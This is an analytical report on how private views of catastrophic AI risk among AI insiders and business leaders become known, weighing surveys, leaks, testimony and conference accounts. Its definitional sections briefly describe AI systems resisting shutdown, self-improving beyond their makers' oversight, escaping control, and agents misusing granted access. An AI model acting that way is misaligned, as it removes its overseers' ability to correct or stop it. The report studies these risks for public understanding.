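# What business leaders and AI executives say in private about catastrophic AI risk

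## The question and how private talk becomes known

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence causes harm on the scale of mass death, or that humanity permanently loses control of it. Some people who build the most capable AI systems think this chance is large enough to worry about, and some of them say that executives in their industry sound more frightened in private than in public. This report looks at two groups to work out whether that is true and how far the worry has spread. Insiders are current and former employees, executives and directors of frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general models. Business leaders are senior executives, directors and investors whose companies do not build such models, though they may buy or invest in them.

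Insiders' private views attract attention mainly because insiders see things that outsiders don't. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) drew on months of conversations with dozens of people inside the companies, and called it reckless to dismiss them, since they work with models the public has not yet seen. Investors have a narrower reason to care. A company that sells shares to the American public must disclose the dangers to its business, and *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) pointed out that for Anthropic and OpenAI these might include existential ones. Business leaders matter because they decide how much AI their companies use and what they let it run, and because politicians tend to listen to them. It also matters whether they have heard the fear from friends in the industry and carried on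 regardless, or have never heard it.

### What the words and percentages mean

Extinction risk is the part of catastrophic risk in which every human dies. Loss of control is harder to define. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses the definition from Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks. Under that definition, one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". This covers a wide range of outcomes, including some in which humans survive but no longer decide much. Permanently losing control of one particular system need not be a catastrophe, as the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) noted.

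Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, reviewed existing definitions of loss of control and found no agreement on its precise meaning. Some writers require an AI more intelligent than humans, and others only a sufficiently capable one. Some treat the loss as irreversible, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily do so. Stix and colleagues propose three degrees, ranging from deviations that people can contain fairly easily, through great damage that they can contain only with difficulty, to human extinction. Bengio and colleagues also describe a slower version, passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that their own control weakens. A chief executive who says over dinner that "we're losing control of this" could mean any of these.

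The same trouble affects p(doom), a person's own estimate of the probability that AI ends in catastrophe, because "doom" has no fixed meaning. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* describes it as a catch-all for autonomous systems that resist shutdown, people using AI to make biological weapons, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI until its makers can no longer follow.

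Two estimates from people at Anthropic are hard to compare because only one specifies an outcome and a period. In September 2025, Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, was asked on stage for his p(doom). He objected to the term but put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, as Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reported. He gave no date and did not say what would count as going that badly. A year later, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems pursue what people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at over 10%.

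Amodei's figure is more than twice Hubinger's, but the two measure different outcomes, so they don't show that Amodei is more worried. Amodei gave a 25% chance that things go really badly. Hubinger's figure is for extinction within ten years, which is only one way for things to go really badly. Hubinger did not give a chance of any terrible outcome at any date. It must be at least as high as the extinction figure, and it could be well above 25%. Retelling can blur the difference, as when Windows Central, covering the Amodei interview, wrote of "a 25 percent chance of AI dooming us all".

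The wording of a survey question affects people's estimates even when the outcome stays the same. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, which Nolan cites, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. When the question named humans' inability to control advanced AI as the cause, the figure was 10%. An outcome can't be more likely to happen from one cause than from any cause, so at least part of the gap must come from the wording or from differences in who answered each question.

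The audience probably matters too. Axios suggests that inside a lab, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while most people who hear "one in ten" think of a plane they would refuse to board.

### Hearing, believing, saying and acting

Hearing a concern, believing it, saying it (to a friend or publicly), and acting on it are different things, but people often treat evidence of one as evidence of another.

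In this invented case, Ruth Adler runs a company that insures cargo ships. At a wedding she sits next to an old flatmate who now works at a frontier AI company. He tells her he thinks there is a one in ten chance that humanity won't survive the next decade. On the drive home she decides that he is exaggerating and that the true figure is perhaps two percent. She mentions it to her husband and, a week later, to a director she trusts. When a shareholder asks about AI at the annual meeting, she talks about faster claims handling. That autumn she signs a contract that lets AI agents settle small claims with no human check, because two competitors already do it.

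If a pollster asked Adler whether anyone she knows had warned her about AI, she would say yes. An analyst reading the transcript of the annual meeting would find no sign of worry and might take the contract as proof that she isn't worried. Adler has a private–public gap, which is a difference between what a person says about the risk in private and in public. The gap can also run the other way. A chief executive might speak gravely about extinction to a parliamentary committee but show little concern about it among colleagues.

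People also don't have to take the steps in order. An executive can sign a public letter because every peer has, without having formed a view, and a company can pay for safety testing because a large customer insists.

### How private talk reaches outsiders

Outsiders almost never hear private conversations directly, and which indirect evidence is best depends on the question. Court documents are the best evidence of what a particular person said, followed by leaked documents, then testimony from someone who was present. Second-hand anecdotes are much weaker. All four are nearly useless for establishing how many people have heard or hold a view. Only anonymous surveys and, to a lesser extent, votes taken in closed meetings help with that. None of these sources shows directly what people believe.

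Court documents come with names and dates, and their writers mostly did not expect strangers to read them. But lawyers and a judge choose what becomes public, and they choose it to settle a legal dispute. Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, which put the founders' emails into evidence, was about whether the company had betrayed its origins as a nonprofit. A jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). At a hearing some weeks before the trial, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled on which evidence, topics and witnesses the jury could see (Bloomberg Government, *Elon Musk’s Ketamine Use Can’t Be Probed in OpenAI Fraud Trial*, 2026). *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports her telling the lawyers: "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence."

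So a shortage of frightened messages in such a record would mean very little, since nobody was collecting them. The messages that do become public can also be hard to interpret. When Musk asked for an early order against OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company, the judge found the founders' emails "highly suggestive" but not enough on their own to show that Musk would probably win, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. She was trying to work out what the founders had promised each other, and their fears are, if anything, harder to infer from an email.

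The person who leaks a document chooses it, usually for a reason, and readers tend to see it without the thread around it. The leaked words may also not be the writer's considered view. In March 2026 an internal memo by Amodei leaked during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Amodei apologised for the tone and said that the memo "does not reflect my careful or considered views". This could be damage control or a fair description of something he wrote on a bad day, and the memo alone isn't enough to tell which. The memo was about politics and a rival company, but a leaked memo about extinction would raise the same doubt. *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reported that an internal OpenAI memo about its own Pentagon contract appeared on social media that same week. Executives who expect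 leaks will write "internal" messages with the public in mind.

First-hand testimony can include details missing from documents, such as tone of voice or a remark in a corridor. But the witness decides what to pass on, and people who speak out may well differ from those who stay quiet. Testimony is strongest when witnesses describe their own beliefs, as Hubinger did, and weaker when they describe other people's. For example, Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that executives who sound sensible in the press "express fear privately". The journalist Taylor Lorenz, quoted in Fortune (2026), objected that Coxon had offered no "receipts", and Axios conceded that warnings of this kind are impossible to validate.

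Coxon resigned two months before any company shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). This is decent evidence that Coxon is sincere and was not trying to push up Anthropic's valuation, because leaving then would be expensive for someone who did not hold the belief. It is much weaker evidence that Coxon read the executives correctly.

Private talk most commonly becomes known through second-hand anecdotes, which are also the weakest channel. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, has talked with several heads of AI companies and repeats what they told him without naming them. In NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, Russell says that pretty much all the leading chief executives have admitted an enormous risk to humanity and will say privately, "I wish I could stop". One of them reportedly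 thought a Chernobyl-scale disaster would be the best case, because it would get governments to regulate. In an interview in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), Russell tells a similar story about a single chief executive who sees an arms race that no company can leave and doubts that governments will step in without such a disaster.

Both may come from one conversation. But a forecast about what would move governments is milder than the view that such a disaster is the best anyone can hope for, and only Russell and the unnamed executive know which one the executive expressed. Russell is also not neutral. He heads an association for safe and ethical AI, and was paid $5,000 an hour to testify about AI's dangers for Musk's side. Several chief executives may still have said such things to him, but the story is one man's summary, and it remains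 a single source even when other people repeat it.

Anonymous surveys remove the most obvious reason for a guarded answer, the fear of being identified. But the pollster chooses the question and whom to contact, and those people decide whether to respond. A senior executive may hand the form to an assistant, and someone who finds the subject absurd may not fill it in. Even a good survey records only the answers people are willing to give on one day to one wording of the question.

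Closed-room votes have most of these weaknesses and some of their own. The organiser of a private meeting of executives asks for a show of hands, or has people vote on their phones, and someone later reports the result. Such meetings often run under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants report what was said but not who said it. The organisers choose the guests and the question, and usually decide whether to make the result public. In a show of hands, people look at how others are voting before they vote. The result can show that a concern is respectable among a certain group of people, but the percentage describes only the people in the room, not chief executives in general.

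### Private speech is not always sincere

All of this assumes that people are honest in private. They often may be, but they also recruit, raise money and bargain in private. A founder who wants a safety-minded researcher to join has reason to dwell on the danger, because it is the argument for joining. According to Coxon in Nolan's article, Anthropic's staff keep racing because they believe no rival would act as responsibly. With an investor, the same founder might play the danger down, or play it up, since a technology powerful enough to be frightening also sounds valuable. An executive who tells Russell, a prominent advocate of regulation, "I wish I could stop" gives up nothing and perhaps gains some goodwill. So it helps to know who was listening, and what the speaker wanted from them, before treating a private remark as evidence of what the speaker believes.

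### The 2023 Statement on AI Risk

The best-known attempt to bring private concern into the open is the *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published on 30 May 2023. It is a 22-word sentence declaring that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In its introduction, the Center explained that people could find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to "open up discussion". It also wanted to create common knowledge, meaning that people who take the risk seriously know that others do too, and know that the others know it.

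*A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed the statement at the outset. They included the chief executives of the three leading AI companies of the time: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and chief technology officer, Mira Murati, also signed, as did Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and Microsoft's chief technology officer and chief scientific officer. The organisers confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, and noted in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that leaders from Meta had not signed. Business leaders from outside the technology industry are hard to find among the prominent signatories.

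Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that the letter was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had until then expressed their concerns only in private. This is also a second-hand anecdote, and it comes from the man who organised the letter, but the signatures give it some support because they show that these people were willing to state their concern publicly when others did so at the same time. The signatures don't show how worried they were. Hendrycks kept the text short so that people who disagreed about the specific dangers and remedies could all sign it, which meant that they signed without giving a probability, a date or a plan. The letter's one sentence did not explicitly mention loss of control or commit anyone to action.

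Later appeals went further. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and, this time, Meta, signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development.

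## Whether business leaders hear the concern from people they know

Few outside business leaders were among the 2023 statement's prominent signatories. They may have considered the risk and judged it to be small, or nobody they trusted may ever have raised it with them. Telling these explanations apart requires information about exposure, which means having heard the concern from someone they know or have met, whether or not they believe it.

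The clearest case of exposure is an executive hearing from a friend who works at OpenAI that AI could kill everyone. The executive knows whether the friend tends to exaggerate, can ask follow-up questions for years, and usually hasn't been picked out as an audience for a message. Hearing it from a speaker at a business association also counts if the room is small enough for people to meet the speaker, although the listeners know that the speaker came to make a case. Hearing it in the news doesn't count, because nearly everyone would then have exposure and the term wouldn't distinguish between executives. Jacob Coxon's post about resigning from Anthropic, for example, had already passed 115 million views when Axios interviewed him on 9 September 2026.

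Retelling complicates this, because one person's warning can lead many people to say they have heard the concern from someone they know. Ruth Adler, the invented insurer whose old flatmate warned her at a wedding, later mentioned the warning to a director she trusts. She doesn't share the concern and half dismissed it as she spoke, but the director would probably still answer yes to a pollster, and so would anyone he tells.

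Pollsters have asked chief executives about their own beliefs, but no published survey appears to cover whether anyone executives know has told them that AI might cause human extinction. A useful survey would have to establish whether the acquaintance worked at a frontier AI company, was giving their own opinion, and meant mass death rather than something like job losses or hacking. The existing evidence on exposure consists of a few accounts of particular gatherings, so nobody can say what share of business leaders have had such a conversation.

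### The conference Paul Tudor Jones described

Paul Tudor Jones, the billionaire founder of the hedge fund Tudor Investment, made the best-known of these meetings public on 6 May 2025, when he told CNBC about a private technology conference he had recently attended. About 40 people were there under the Chatham House Rule, so Jones could describe what happened but not name anyone.

After a panel of people who develop leading AI models, guests in a breakout session had to agree or disagree that there is a one in ten chance that AI kills half of humanity within 20 years. That is how Jones described the proposition, according to the parts of an unofficial transcript printed in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Paul Tudor Jones To CNBC*. He said that "the vast majority of the room moved to disagree side". All four developers agreed with the proposition, according to Axios' *Paul Tudor Jones issues warnings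 about AI, tariffs*. Jones was vague about the reasons. He mentioned "biohacking" and "weapons", and did not immediately reply when Axios asked for more.

Hedge Fund Alpha and Axios each gave an accurate but partial account of this result. The excerpts in Hedge Fund Alpha include the room's disagreement but not the developers' votes, while Axios reported the developers' position but not the room's. Someone who read only the excerpts would think a group of well-informed people had rejected the idea, and someone who read only Axios would think the experts were unanimous.

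If Jones remembered everything correctly, the four developers' agreement is the more striking half of the account, because they build the systems. If only half of all top developers would agree with the proposition, four picked at random and voting in secret would all agree one time in sixteen. But the organisers chose the panel, and people who "moved" to one side of a room could see where everyone else was going. The four may also have had different things in mind. Axios wrote that they "argued in favor" of the proposition, and people sometimes argue for a claim to start a discussion. A later essay by Jones says that they agreed with it, which makes real agreement more likely, although the essay is the same witness's account of the same afternoon.

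The other guests could have disagreed for different reasons. Most probably thought the chance was lower than 10%, but a guest who thought it was 30% might also have disagreed if she took the proposition to mean exactly 10%. So might a guest who expected AI either to kill everybody or to do no great harm. Even those who thought the chance was lower may have been worried. A guest who put it at 5% would have disagreed, but half of humanity is about four billion people, so her estimate implies 200 million expected deaths.

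The proposition described a catastrophic risk but not extinction, since half of humanity would survive. The reference to biological weapons suggests people misusing AI more than humans losing control of it.

The guests' attendance matters more to the question of exposure than their votes. Everyone in the room heard insiders say in person that AI had a substantial chance of killing billions of people, and most of the guests then disagreed. So exposure doesn't reliably produce belief, even when the warning comes from four people with obvious expertise. It may have had more effect on Jones, who had already heard the public version. He told CNBC that two months before the conference, he had heard Elon Musk say on Joe Rogan's podcast that there was a 20% chance AI could annihilate humanity. After the conference, he went on television to talk about it, stressing that he was no technology expert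 but had spent his life managing risk. He said AI developers deserved credit for admitting the danger, "and yet we're doing nothing right now".

Jones discussed AI again in a June 2025 interview, covered in Bloomberg's *Paul Tudor Jones Fears AI Job Losses Will Worsen Social Division* (2025). He focused on unemployment and inequality and urged politicians to think about how to regulate AI. His essay, which the Indian investment firm Marcellus quotes at length, also opened with jobs before turning to the conference. In it he wrote that one of the developers thought AI without guardrails would make it "infinitely easier to weaponize a viral epidemic". Jones wanted Congress to drop a proposed ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws, to require watermarks on AI-generated content, and to set up a commission on how to share the gains from productivity. He also wanted talks with China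 on shared safety protocols. Only some of this relates closely to the risk of half of humanity dying, and it is hard to tell whether catastrophe was still his main worry or had become one of several.

A year later he attended another such gathering. Squawk Pod's *Paul Tudor Jones with an AI Outlook 5/7/26* (2026) introduced him as "fresh off an intimate AI conference", with things to report about AI's opportunities, regulation and dangers. If the same sort of people are invited each year, this kind of exposure will be concentrated among a few well-connected investors and will not reach most chief executives.

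Jain's *Paul Tudor Jones Draws Apple II Parallel For ChatGPT, Claude Code* reports that Jones told CNBC AI shares still had room to rise, by analogy with the productivity booms that followed the personal computer and the internet. His investments are little evidence of whether he believes his own warning, because somebody who accepts the 10% figure still thinks it 90% likely that AI won't kill half of humanity in the next 20 years, and a bet against AI shares would do little good if it did. Jones made a similar point in 2025, when he told CNBC that markets were irrelevant to this topic.

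### Coxon and the Partnership for New York City

In September 2026, the month he resigned from Anthropic, Coxon held a session with the Partnership for New York City, according to the New York Times' DealBook newsletter. *Partnership Testimony on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Consequential Decisions* (Pena, 2026) describes the Partnership as a nonprofit of more than 300 corporate, investment and entrepreneurial firms. That testimony, given to a New York State Senate committee in January, was about regulating high-risk uses of AI in the private sector, not human extinction.

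The session is good evidence that the concern had reached organised business in New York, and that a business group thought its members should hear it from an insider. It is weaker evidence of what those members believe. The organisation has 300 member firms, but that doesn't mean 300 chief executives attended, and those who did may have come for many reasons, including curiosity about a speaker who had been all over the news.

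Coxon was also presumably a stranger to most of these executives, and they already knew from the news roughly what he thought. Meeting him was useful because they could ask him questions and judge for themselves whether he seemed sensible. But he was an invited speaker, and they met him only after the publicity. Some of the executives may have had friends at Anthropic even though they invited a former employee, since people also invite speakers on subjects they know well. We therefore can't tell from the session how many of them had heard the same thing from a friend years before.

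### Bank chiefs, investors and other channels

Business leaders also hear about AI's dangers in meetings about risks other than extinction. In April 2026 Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell and Treasury secretary Scott Bessent met privately with the heads of the largest American banks to discuss the cybersecurity risk from Mythos, a new Anthropic model, according to CBS News' *Fed Chair Jerome Powell, Treasury's Bessent and top bank CEOs met*. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs attended, and that Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan was invited but couldn't come. Officials wanted to make sure that the banks knew about the risk and were defending their systems.

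This was a serious warning about AI, given in person to some of the most powerful people in American business, but it came from government officials and was about hackers. If a pollster asked those five bankers whether anyone had privately warned them about dangerous AI, all five could truthfully say yes, and a careless reader would count them among those warned about extinction. The meeting shows that a warning about AI can reach the top of an industry within a day or so when someone with authority decides it should. No official is known to have called a similar meeting about AI killing everyone.

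Prospective investors can read about the risk in company filings. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, its mandatory disclosures, called risk factors, included what a Fortune headline described as the end of humanity. But reading a prospectus isn't the same as hearing the concern from someone they know, because lawyers write it for a general audience and readers can't ask them what it means.

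Investors can also raise concerns with AI companies, and they don't always wait for an insider to speak to them privately first. Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, urged Anthropic to pause its plans to go public until it had dealt with worries about governance, safety and the pace of development, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*. Levine's office helps manage the city's pension funds, though he is an elected official and not a business leader.

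AI insiders and business leaders can talk at the World Economic Forum in Davos, at investor dinners and during executives' visits to AI companies. Business leaders may well hear the concern mostly on these occasions, but for now this is a guess, because there is no good public record of what people say there about catastrophe.

### "If this were serious, I would have heard it"

Suppose the chief executive of a supermarket chain has been to none of these meetings. She knows several people who work in AI, and none of them has told her that it might kill everyone. She concludes that the talk of extinction is mostly unfounded, because she thinks people she knows would have told her about a serious danger.

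The argument has some merit, because people often learn that a company is in trouble from a friend who works there, long before the newspapers report it. But it rests on four assumptions: serious danger would worry insiders, she knows insiders, worried insiders would tell her, and she has heard nothing.

Insiders would probably worry if the danger were serious, but their level of concern is an imprecise guide to how serious it is. Some of the danger may come from future systems that insiders understand little better than anyone else. People who find the work frightening may leave, as Coxon did, or never join. On the other hand, some people joined AI companies because they were worried, which would make concern more common inside than the evidence warrants. So even if she knew exactly how many insiders were concerned, she would need other evidence to judge how dangerous AI was.

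It is more doubtful that a supermarket executive knows the right insiders. Frontier AI companies employ few people compared with the businesses that buy from them, so many business leaders probably have no friends there, and those who do may know the wrong people. *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) describes a New York City Council hearing on 5 October 2026 at which former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described a reckless culture. Coxon said it was "more likely than not" that humanity loses control of AI. Staff representing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta told the same officials that their systems were improving people's daily lives and that they were intensely focused on safety. The executive's contacts are more likely to resemble these representatives, because their job is to talk to outsiders.

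A business leader may not hear the concern even from a worried friend in the AI industry. Jacob Coxon's case suggests that a belief can be well known inside an industry and still be news to other people. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* reports that he acknowledged he wasn't revealing any secret about what AI's leaders believed. Gizmodo's staff were amazed at how many people reacted to what the staff saw as old news. Some of those people had surely come across the idea before and ignored it, but the size of the reaction is hard to explain if worried insiders routinely told everyone they knew.

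She may also be wrong that she has heard nothing. She probably wouldn't remember a friend saying "enjoy it while it lasts" at a barbecue, whether he was joking or being as direct as he was willing to be in that setting.

#### How much silence is worth

A small calculation shows how these doubts add up. Let *k* be the number of insiders she knows, *c* the share of them who are concerned about catastrophe, and *v* the chance that a concerned contact has said so to her. Each contact has then warned her with probability *c* × *v*, and has not done so with probability 1 − *cv*. If the contacts act independently, the chance that all of them have kept quiet is (1 − *cv*)^*k*. The chance that she has heard the concern from at least one of them is whatever remains:

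1 − (1 − *cv*)^*k*

The numbers here are invented, because nobody has measured *c* or *v* for business leaders' contacts. If half of the insiders she knows think their industry might cause a catastrophe, and each of those has a one in five chance of having told her, then with five contacts she has a 41% chance of having heard the concern, so she has probably heard nothing. With twenty contacts, the chance rises to 88%.

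To learn anything from silence, she has to compare this with a world in which fewer people are concerned. The table uses a world in which only a tenth of her contacts are. Its last column gives the strength of the evidence, where 1 would mean that silence is equally likely in both worlds and so is no evidence of which one she is in.

| Insider contacts (*k*) | Chance that a concerned contact says so (*v*) | Chance of hearing if half are concerned | Chance of hearing if a tenth are concerned | Silence if a tenth are concerned, compared with if half are |
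|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 10% | 2% | 1.1 times as likely |
| 5 | 0.2 | 41% | 10% | 1.5 times as likely |
| 20 | 0.2 | 88% | 33% | 5.5 times as likely |
| 20 | 0.05 | 40% | 10% | 1.5 times as likely |
| 5 | 0.8 | 92% | 34% | 8.5 times as likely |

If she starts by thinking the two worlds are equally likely, silence from five contacts should raise her probability of being in the less worried one from 50% to about 60%. Silence from twenty should raise it to about 85%. The argument therefore has some force for a well-connected investor in San Francisco, provided that *v* is as high as 0.2. If *v* is only 0.05, silence from twenty contacts should raise the probability to only about 60%.

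Silence is also much stronger evidence against widespread concern than against any concern at all. With twenty contacts and *v* at 0.2, silence is only about 1.5 times as likely if none of them is concerned as it is if a tenth are, and a tenth would not be reassuring among people who build the technology.

Hearing the concern once can be stronger evidence than not hearing it. An executive with five contacts is about four times as likely to have heard the concern from at least one of them if half are concerned than if a tenth are. With twenty contacts, she is less than three times as likely, because she has a fair chance of hearing it from someone even if concern is rare. Hearing the concern once is therefore weaker evidence that it is common for an executive who knows many people in AI.

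#### Contacts who know each other

All of this assumes that contacts decide independently whether to speak, which they probably don't. Colleagues pick up the same opinions and the same sense of what they can say to outsiders, so twenty friends from one company can amount to far fewer than twenty independent sources.

Suppose her twenty contacts belong to a single circle, which has an even chance of having an unspoken rule against discussing this with outsiders. If the rule exists, nobody says anything. If it doesn't, each concerned contact has a 40% chance of having told her. The average chance that a concerned contact has told her is still 20%. But if half of them are concerned, her chance of having heard falls from 88% to 49%, and silence is only about 1.4 times as likely in the less worried world as in this one, down from 5.5 times.

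More contacts from the same circle wouldn't help. If 200 of them stayed silent, she could be nearly certain that the rule exists, but she would learn almost nothing about what they believe, because the rule keeps people quiet whether or not they are frightened. She would learn more from five people at different companies who have never met.

Warnings have the same problem. If three friends tell her that AI might end humanity, and all three got the idea from the same colleague's talk, she has heard something closer to one opinion than to three.

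#### What she already knows from elsewhere

The supermarket executive's argument also overlooks what insiders have said publicly. The heads of three leading AI companies signed the 2023 statement, and Hubinger has published his estimate of extinction risk. These statements don't show how common such views are among the people she knows, and some of the speakers may have other motives. But they are direct evidence that insiders are concerned, while her friends' silence is at best indirect evidence that they aren't. The silence is usually more likely to mean that she doesn't know many insiders, or that the ones she knows don't bring the subject up.

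The second of these, *v*, is the chance that a concerned friend has told her, and it should rise a great deal if she asks. The last row of the table describes five contacts who have an 80% chance of telling her if they are concerned. If none of them voices concern, that is stronger evidence than silence from twenty contacts who were never asked. A friend may still be less than candid, particularly if her company is a customer.

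## What business leaders believe and what their companies do about it

Executives who have heard the concern don't necessarily believe it. Only one published survey of chief executives appears to have included a direct question about whether AI could destroy humanity. It dates from June 2023, about two weeks after the Center for AI Safety released its statement on extinction.

### The Yale survey of June 2023

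Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, a management professor at Yale, polls the chief executives who attend his summits. At a virtual summit that June, 119 responded, including the heads of Walmart and Coca-Cola. Egan reported in *42% of CEOs say AI could destroy humanity* that 34% thought AI could destroy humanity in ten years and 8% thought five. The other 58% said this could never happen and they were "not worried". On a separate question, 42% said the potential catastrophe was overstated and 58% said it was not.

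The 42% in the headline combines the ten-year and five-year answers. It shows how many of these executives thought the destruction of humanity was possible, which is a weaker claim than thinking it likely. An executive who put the chance at one in a thousand could honestly have chosen either "ten years" or "never", since people often use "never" for things they consider very unlikely. Anyone who thought the danger would come only after the next decade had no obvious answer.

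The answers about whether AI could destroy humanity also fit badly with the answers about overstatement. Of the 119 executives, 69 (58%) said that AI could never destroy humanity, and the same number said that the potential catastrophe was not overstated. If all 119 answered both questions, at least 19 of them (69 + 69 − 119), or 16%, gave both of those answers. The number is that low only if all 50 executives who thought AI could destroy humanity also said that the catastrophe was not overstated. If ten of the 50 thought the danger was real but exaggerated, which is a sensible view, the number rises to 29.

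The two questions were probably about different things, because otherwise it is hard to see how anyone could think both that AI will never destroy humanity and that talk of catastrophe is not overstated. "Potential catastrophe" may have made some executives think of mass unemployment or widespread disinformation. Others may have chosen "never" because they expected nothing within ten years. The wording leaves it unclear how many respondents had extinction in mind.

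Egan also reports that 87% said the potential opportunity of AI was not overstated. Again assuming everyone answered both questions, at least 34 of the 50 executives who thought AI could destroy humanity were in that majority. An executive who invests heavily in AI may therefore also think it could destroy humanity.

The 119 chief executives who answered the poll were not a random sample. Taylor (2023) noted in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* that the summit was invitation-only, so the respondents were people whom the organisers had chosen and who had agreed to attend and answer the poll. They may worry more or less than other chief executives, and polling more guests of the same kind wouldn't reveal which. Even a random sample of 119 would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so a result of 42% would be compatible with a true figure anywhere from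 33% to 51%. The timing of the poll probably also affected the answers, because the extinction statement was still in the news and Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists behind modern AI, had recently begun to warn that machines could take control from people.

Yale has kept polling chief executives but doesn't appear to have published another result on its 2023 question, so we can't tell whether executives have become more or less worried as AI has improved. In September 2025, for example, Fortune (2025) reported a Yale poll in which 80% of chief executives said that President Trump's pressure on the Federal Reserve was not in the country's long-term interest. Yale also held a summit in June 2024 at which AI was a main subject. Sonnenfeld and Tian (2024) report in *200 top CEOs reveal how AI is already transforming their sectors* that the head of Chipotle described a robot that makes tortilla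 chips, and the head of Kroger said that AI modelling had helped to halve checkout times. Worries raised there included energy, cybersecurity, the cost of complying with regulation and whether the spending would pay off.

### What surveys ask now

Chief executives now answer many questions about AI, nearly all about business. The audit, tax and advisory firm KPMG surveyed 400 chief executives of large American companies for its 2026 outlook. *KPMG's CEO on why AI safety isn't another Y2K* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that cybersecurity ranked first among the risks they listed. Of the executives, 85% said cybercrime and cyber insecurity would affect their organisation's prosperity over the next three years, and 48% were increasing their investment in cybersecurity, the highest share for any risk. AI was a large part of the reason, with 78% citing targeted attacks and social engineering (tricking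 people into handing over passwords or money) that use AI, and 73% citing the risks to data and privacy from deploying AI agents.

KPMG has a commercial interest in the subject. Tim Walsh, who heads the American firm, told Lichtenberg that the risk in companies' ageing computer systems was "a multi-billion dollar business opportunity". This may help explain why KPMG asked the questions it did, though it is no reason to doubt the answers.

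KPMG (2026) had also polled 100 chief executives earlier in the year, and none of the published results concerns catastrophe. The closest is that 80% were concerned about "AI agent insider threats". KPMG doesn't define the phrase, but it presumably covers agents that misuse the access a company has given them. Such an agent is at least briefly outside the company's control, which is a small version of what frightens some AI insiders. But a chief executive can worry about an agent leaking customer records without thinking that one could threaten humanity.

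The Conference Board, a business think tank, polls chief executives every quarter with the Business Council, an association of chief executives. In February 2026, AI or new technology topped their list of concerns for the first time since the Conference Board began asking about AI in 2024. Axios' *Even the CEOs are worried about AI now* (2026) reported that 60% of the 142 respondents named it. Axios also described a stock market so nervous that an announcement from a former karaoke company could send shares tumbling, and the respondents were more likely worried about this than about extinction. By July, 58% of 136 chief executives named AI or new technology, behind cybersecurity at 63%. The Conference Board's *US CEO Confidence* specifies that these are risks to the executives' own industries.

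The autumn survey ran from 21 September to 5 October, when Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was still recent news. In *CEO confidence drops into negative territory*, Peck (2026) reported that concern about AI, cybersecurity and geopolitics had risen significantly in three months, and that 94% of the 131 respondents put cybersecurity threats among their top AI-related concerns. Some respondents may have had Coxon's warning in mind, but the reported figures don't show whether they did.

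Other surveys focus more on day-to-day management. The executive search firm Egon Zehnder (2026) found that AI had become chief executives' most critical challenge. In a Conference Board survey reported in Georgia CEO's *Survey* (2026), 46% of American chief executives said their top AI priority for the year was measuring the return on investment. Deloitte's *North American CFOs express concerns about AI governance and risk management* (2026) found that finance chiefs worry most about uncertain costs, transparency and managing risks.

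None of this shows that executives are unworried about extinction. A survey with no item on catastrophe can't measure how many respondents worry about it. An executive could tick the single box for "AI and new technology" because she is worried about human extinction or about a competitor's better chatbot. Asking her about risks to her company's prosperity over three years is also a poor way to find out what she expects to happen to humanity over ten. She could put the chance of extinction at 10% and still leave it out, because hackers are much more likely to affect next year's results.

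A pollster could learn a lot by anonymously asking a random sample of chief executives for the percentage chance that AI kills most people by a given year. Wording the question differently for half of them would show how much the wording affects the answers, which nobody can tell from the Yale results.

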